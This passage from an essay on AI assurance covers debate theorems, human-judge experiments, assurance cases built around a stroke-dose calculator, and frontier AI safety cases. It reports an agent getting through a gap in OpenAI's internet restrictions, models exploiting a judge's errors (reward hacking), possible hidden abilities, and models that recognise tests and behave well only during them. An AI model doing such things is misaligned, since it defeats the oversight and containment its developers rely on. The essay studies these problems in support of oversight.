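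"Not much more" computing power also needs qualification, because the bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The first version of the paper defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and joined the paper as authors in the July 2026 version.

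### Experiments with human judges

The theorems assume that the judge gets the final question right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how people judge in practice, with 507 decisions across five experiments. The participants, who were not experts, chose between a true and a false statement about one of ten scientific or technological developments, such as supersonic airliners. About half began with a false belief about the topic. In the basic experiment, each person chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

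Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But judging by the percentages, the debate group had only about 90 people and the comparison group about 80, so the difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance.

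After the debate, 42% of judges still chose the false statement, when guessing would give 50%. The theorems assume far more reliable judges. The result is only indirect evidence against that assumption, because each debater had three short turns and the judge decided the whole question rather than a single disputed step. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements, and no experts in the topics checked them.

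Two results suggest how to get better verdicts. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' votes and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy after debate was 65.3%. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. A system could accept those verdicts and send the other questions to experts.

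Other experiments with people have had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read debates about COVID-19 judged 70.1% of claims correctly. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but short debates without full access to the text did not help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging with help from an AI system that is usually right, and finds that useful help is hard to provide.

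Because human judges are slow and expensive, developers would like to replace them with AI. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate but did not significantly help most other AI judges when researchers had not given them beliefs in advance. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer about twice as often as an incorrect one. In panels of different models, judges in the minority abandoned incorrect answers more often than correct ones.

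*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is more encouraging. Researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. With ordinary training, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors. When a second model criticised its answers, the judge remained accurate, although the researchers warn that the critic can learn to exploit the judge too. Safety cases based on debate, discussed in the next section, have to combine such evidence with the theorems.

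### Agreement with the judges

Conformal prediction and debate both guarantee agreement with human judgement, which is the same as truth only where that judgement is reliable. For conformal prediction, people must be right about typical answers, and experts can relabel a sample to estimate how often they are. Debate relies on people being right about whichever question a debater chooses. A debater may choose a question because people tend to get it wrong, so people's accuracy on typical questions is weak evidence that they will judge it correctly.

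The truth of some claims depends only on people's judgement. Whether a letter is polite depends on how readers take it, so a guarantee that most readers would call it polite is enough. But whether a dose causes bleeding depends on the patient's body, so people can agree about it and still be wrong. In the Pennsylvania case, a pharmacist who relied on the mistaken weight in the record would have found the order for 90 mg correct, and a hundred pharmacists with the same record would probably have agreed.

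## Can an assurance case join proofs to evidence and judgement?

A hospital deciding whether to use a dosing assistant has to weigh proofs together with clinical trials, software tests, expert opinion and its own policy on risk. Engineers in safety-critical industries combine such material in an assurance case. NCC Group (2024) defines this as documented evidence that provides "a convincing and valid argument" that a system is dependable enough for a given use in a given environment. If the claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

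### The parts of a case

An assurance case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, treats the explicit argument as the main novelty. Under older standards, developers had to carry out specified tests and reviews but did not have to explain why the results meant that the system was safe. In an assurance case, they divide a top claim into sub-claims until evidence directly supports each one.

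For the dosing assistant, the top claim could be:

**In this hospital's stroke unit, the assistant's advice on alteplase doses is acceptably safe.**

This is much narrower than the developer's claim that the assistant never gives harmful dosing advice, but a hospital could realistically collect evidence for it:

| | Sub-claim | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The recommended dose is never above 0.9 mg per kg of recorded weight, or 90 mg in total | Lean proof | Proved |
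| 2 | The recorded weight is at most 5% above the patient's real weight | Audit of scales and records | Measured |
| 3 | For suitable patients, the benefits of a dose up to 0.945 mg per kg justify its risks | Clinical trials, and doctors' opinion on the extra 5% | Measured and judged |
| 4 | The assistant recommends the drug only for suitable patients | Tests on past cases that stroke doctors have labelled | Measured against judgements |
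| 5 | The advice has no other serious hazards | Review by doctors, nurses and pharmacists | Judged |
| 6 | The remaining risk is acceptable | Hospital policy | Decided |

In the argument, sub-claims 1 and 2 together limit the dose to 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 mg per kg of the patient's real weight. Sub-claims 3 and 4 imply that this dose is acceptable for everyone advised to have it, and the last two deal with any remaining risk.

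Only sub-claim 1 has a proof, and even that needs informal support. In lecture slides, Rushby (2016) classes formal verification as evidence rather than as part of the argument, and lists ways it can mislead, including unfaithful specifications and inadequate models. A case should include evidence that each problem is absent. For the calculator, somebody has to test whether the hospital's program gives the same doses as the Lean function, and a pharmacist has to confirm that the theorem uses the limits on the label.

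### Searching for doubts

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so they may overlook its weaknesses. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose a method that makes searching for weaknesses part of writing the case. They had seen conventional assurance cases work poorly for new kinds of system, such as autonomous machines that rely on machine learning.

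Bloomfield and Rushby call a reason to doubt a case a "defeater". A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For sub-claim 2, this could be a record in which somebody had entered pounds as kilograms. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim. For example, if the audit covered only patients who could stand on a scale, it would be weak evidence about those who couldn't, and a stroke unit may have many such patients.

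A reviewer might also notice that sub-claim 1 would hold even if the calculator always returned zero. The developers could respond by proving that the result is exactly the label dose for the recorded weight. The finished case records the doubt and the response, so the next reviewer can judge whether the response was good enough.

The search is complete when the case is "indefeasible", meaning roughly that no remaining doubt or new information would change the decision. Reviewers cannot be sure they have reached that point, because they cannot list information they have not thought of. But the standard encourages them to ask what would change their minds. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which describes software for checking such cases, explains that reviewers can also write counterclaims and whole counter-cases to reduce confirmation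 bias.

### Should the argument be formal too?

Assurance 2.0 keeps its arguments in ordinary language but makes them as deductive as possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Rushby had earlier proposed writing as much of the argument as possible in symbolic logic. He argued that proof tools could largely eliminate doubt about an argument's logic, so that experts could spend their time on doubt about its premises.

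In the dosing case, let *d* be the recommended dose in milligrams, *r* the recorded weight and *w* the real weight, both in kilograms. The step from the first two sub-claims is then:

- *d* ≤ 0.9 × *r* (proved)
- *r* ≤ 1.05 × *w* (from the audit)
- therefore *d* ≤ 0.945 × *w*

A proof checker would accept this, but would reject the conclusion if somebody deleted the second line. Rushby suggested that reviewers could explore a case by removing an assumption and seeing where the proof fails. Informal judgements would enter as axioms. Reviewers satisfied with a document that supports a premise would record their approval as an axiom, and the software would work out what followed from it.

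*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) presents a language for writing assurance cases inside the proof assistant Isabelle. Informal claims, test results and machine-checked proofs appear in one document, with explicit links between them. The software guarantees that the case is well formed and consistent, and that readers can trace each claim to its support. In the paper's example, the researchers proved that a system meets its security requirements and combined the proofs with other evidence in a security case. They do not expect to formalise everything, because formal methods depend on models that people validate informally.

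Graydon (2015), in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, asked whether formalising arguments does any good. He surveyed 20 papers that proposed it in some form. Six claimed or implied that checking an argument by machine would justify greater confidence in its conclusion, but none had substantial evidence for this. Only one tried to show that the errors a proof checker can find are common in real cases. It cited a study by William Greenwell and colleagues, who had examined three safety arguments and found 45 fallacies, including:

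- 16 uses of the wrong reasons for a claim
- 10 misuses of language, all of them ambiguities
- 5 omissions of key evidence

None of the kinds of fallacy they found was strictly a fault in logical form, so it is unclear whether a proof checker would have helped.

Graydon illustrates the difficulty with a fictional company called the Desert Bank. A computer told that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers will conclude that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The dosing case could contain the same mistake. In sub-claim 3, "suitable patients" might mean people who met the trials' entry criteria, while in sub-claim 4 it might mean people whom the hospital's doctors consider suitable. If the formal version used one symbol for both, a checker would accept the argument, even though the trials would not support the dose for a patient who was suitable only in the doctors' judgement.

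Graydon also points out that making an argument deductive can move the doubt from the logic to a premise. In many safety arguments, the premises are that engineers looked for hazards adequately and dealt with all the hazards they found, and the conclusion is that all hazards are under control. A hazard that nobody found would make the conclusion false. Changing the first premise to "the engineers found all the hazards" makes the logic valid, but the new premise is hard to believe. The change may still be worthwhile, because reviewers can see exactly what they have to believe. In the dosing case, sub-claim 5 is a premise of this kind.

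Formal arguments also have drawbacks. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may be unable to read symbolic logic. If this leads them to make more mistakes than the checker finds, the system could become less safe. Graydon proposed experiments to measure the benefits and drawbacks, such as testing how well people from different professions understand the same argument in symbols and in ordinary language.

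His review shows that evidence for the benefits of formalisation is lacking, not that formalisation fails. He chose and classified the papers alone. He credits Rushby as the only author to say openly that the benefits were a hypothesis. Human reviewers also miss errors. In Greenwell's work, two reviewers each overlooked fallacies that the other had found, and nobody knew how often reviewers miss errors of pure logic.

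For a case with six sub-claims, a proof checker would add very little. Software is more likely to help with a large case about a system that keeps changing. If the hospital's developer updates the language model, the tests behind sub-claim 4 are out of date. Explicit links between claims and evidence would let software flag every claim that depends on those tests. Flagging them doesn't require symbolic logic, so Isabelle/SACM's links may be more useful than its ability to check inferences.

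Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, applies this idea to AI development. Test results become machine-readable statements, and rules combine them into a "living" safety case that changes with the system. Two of the examples also show why people have to review the rules:

- Two image classifiers withstand attacks with scores of 0.8 and 0.6. Zhao suggests that a conservative rule might give the combination the lower score, 0.6. But if the scores are shares of test images, both classifiers may be right on only 40% of them. If the combined system always followed the wrong classifier when they disagreed, its score would be 0.4.
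- A chatbot that looks up documents before answering counts as "truthful" if its documents are certified as accurate and its search finds the relevant ones often enough. Neither condition tests whether the answers agree with the documents.

A machine could apply both rules without error and still reach a false conclusion.

### Calculating confidence in a whole case

Regulators want to know how much confidence a case justifies, partly so that they can ask for less work when less is at stake. Rushby (2017) gives the example of DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software that sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for much less critical software. A measure of confidence could show how much assurance is lost by dropping the other 45.

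Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate a number for confidence in an assurance argument. Some use Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities according to how claims depend on one another. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which can represent a lack of evidence separately from evidence against a claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined these methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. According to Rushby, they looked at 12 proposals. They tested the proposals with counterexamples, and their abstract reports little evidence that safety practitioners would get trustworthy results from any of the methods. Proponents had usually offered one example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past systems.

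One plausible answer is weak support for a method because a bad method can also produce it. Suppose a method averages the confidence in each sub-claim. If experts are 99% confident in each of the first five sub-claims of the dosing case, the average is 99%, which seems reasonable. If they then learn that the recorded weights are almost always wrong, and their confidence in sub-claim 2 falls to 10%, the average is still 81%. But the probability that all five are true can't be above 10%.

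Adding up the doubts avoids this problem. If the doubts about the first five sub-claims are 0.1%, 2%, 1%, 3% and 5%, they total 11.1%, so the probability that all five are true is at least 88.9%, whether or not the errors are related. (Sub-claim 6 is a decision, so it has no probability of being true.) One can then compare improvements:

| Change | Total doubt | Lower bound on confidence |
|---|---|---|
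| Case as above | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Without the proof, if doubt about the calculator is then 1% | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| With a second weighing that reduces doubt about weights to 0.5% | 9.6% | 90.4% |

On these invented figures, a second weighing would add more confidence than the proof did.

However, adding up the doubts can make a more careful case look much worse. If reviewers replaced the vague sub-claim 5 with 50 claims about particular hazards and had 1% doubt about each, the total for those claims alone would be 50%, compared with 5% for the original. Knowing how the claims depend on one another can give a tighter bound, but the inputs would still be people's estimates.

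Bloomfield's slides (NCC Group, 2024) include the sum of doubts among several calculations whose stated purpose is to explore trade-offs, "not deliver verdict". This is a sensible use of the numbers, given what Graydon and Holloway found. An evaluator gives the verdict, and takes responsibility for it, by signing a statement that begins "On the basis of this case" and gives a personal judgement about the system.

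### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI systems should be able to explain, for example with a safety case, why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". The context in the dosing case is a single stroke unit, but for a general-purpose model it includes millions of users with different aims, some of them hostile. That makes it much harder for the developer to support a sub-claim that there are no other serious hazards.

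*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by Barrett and colleagues, applies Assurance 2.0 to this problem. They assess an argument's logic separately from the probabilities of the claims that rest directly on evidence, and then consider doubts and residual risks. They chose the method although no more than two of 19 practitioners in a survey had named it as a way to gain confidence. They expect comparisons to help people deciding on deployment, but do not promise a reliable probability for the top claim. A proof could at most establish that the argument's logic is valid. The evidence would come mainly from measurements, and the probabilities would depend on judgement.

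The theorems about debate in the previous section could support a different kind of safety case, since they describe conditions under which training rewards honest answers. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute sketched such a case for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. It has four main claims, which need different kinds of support:

| Claim | Proved | Measured or judged |
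|---|---|---|
| The system has become good at debate | Nothing | Its results in training, and whether it could be hiding its ability |
| A system that is good at debate is mostly honest | Theorems about idealised debates | Whether human judges and real debates meet the theorems' assumptions |
| The system stays mostly honest in use | Nothing | Results from continued training and monitoring |
| Its work can tolerate some errors | Nothing specific to debate | Experts' judgement of what a few bad answers could do |

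The theorems contribute directly only to the second claim, and the experiments with human judges in the previous section give only weak support for the theorems' assumptions. Buhl and colleagues present their case as a sketch and identify research problems that would need to be solved before it could be convincing. Its structure is already useful because it shows that a better theorem about debate would leave three of the four claims almost unchanged.

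AI companies have begun to use the term "safety case" for their own procedures. On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier training run continues with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment.

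The documentation covers three kinds of safeguard: training that discourages misbehaviour, containment of the model, and monitoring. Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), describes how OpenAI would review it:

1. Another member of the team writes a dissenting report, which looks for gaps in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
2. The training team responds.
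3. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissenting report is a search for defeaters, and the last step treats the case as claims that can become false. Both are good practice, but nearly all the support for the case would come from measurement and judgement, such as tests of the model's behaviour and attacks on its sandbox, the restricted environment where it runs.

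Proofs could contribute most to containment, because it depends on software and networks that engineers can specify precisely. As with seL4, engineers could prove that programs communicate only through approved channels, but the proof would have to cover every relevant channel. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A proof about the sandbox alone would not have ruled this out if the gap was in a part of the network that the formal model omitted.

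In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the guidelines a good aspirational list and far better than existing practice, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worried about relying on a list of risks. This resembles Graydon's point about hazards, but an advanced AI could make the problem worse by looking for a route that is not on the list.

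By November, OpenAI had gone further, reporting in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before models moved from research to internal use and then to public release. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from their sandboxes. These tests can reveal a false premise in a safety case, but a failed escape attempt is only limited evidence that a stronger model would fail too.

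OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it describes as complementing its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not lead models to attempt subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
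- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo can check these claims against training data, test results and records, but none of the claims has an agreed formal definition. Someone must decide what counts as "subversion", and a model might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. If Apollo saw no attempts at subversion, that would therefore support the third claim only to the extent that its methods could have detected them.

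### Who can challenge the premises

An assurance case opens its informal steps to challenge, but only people who are allowed to read it can challenge them. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. If it does, readers will know that some evidence is missing, but they can't judge that evidence for themselves.

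A hospital could let everyone who uses the dosing assistant read its assurance case. Before the Pennsylvania accident, a nurse who had seen pounds entered as kilograms could have challenged sub-claim 2, and the hospital might have introduced a second weighing. But the reviewers might instead have accepted the sub-claim because an audit found nearly every weight correct. The physician would then have entered the wrong weight even though the case was complete, with a valid argument and a sound proof.
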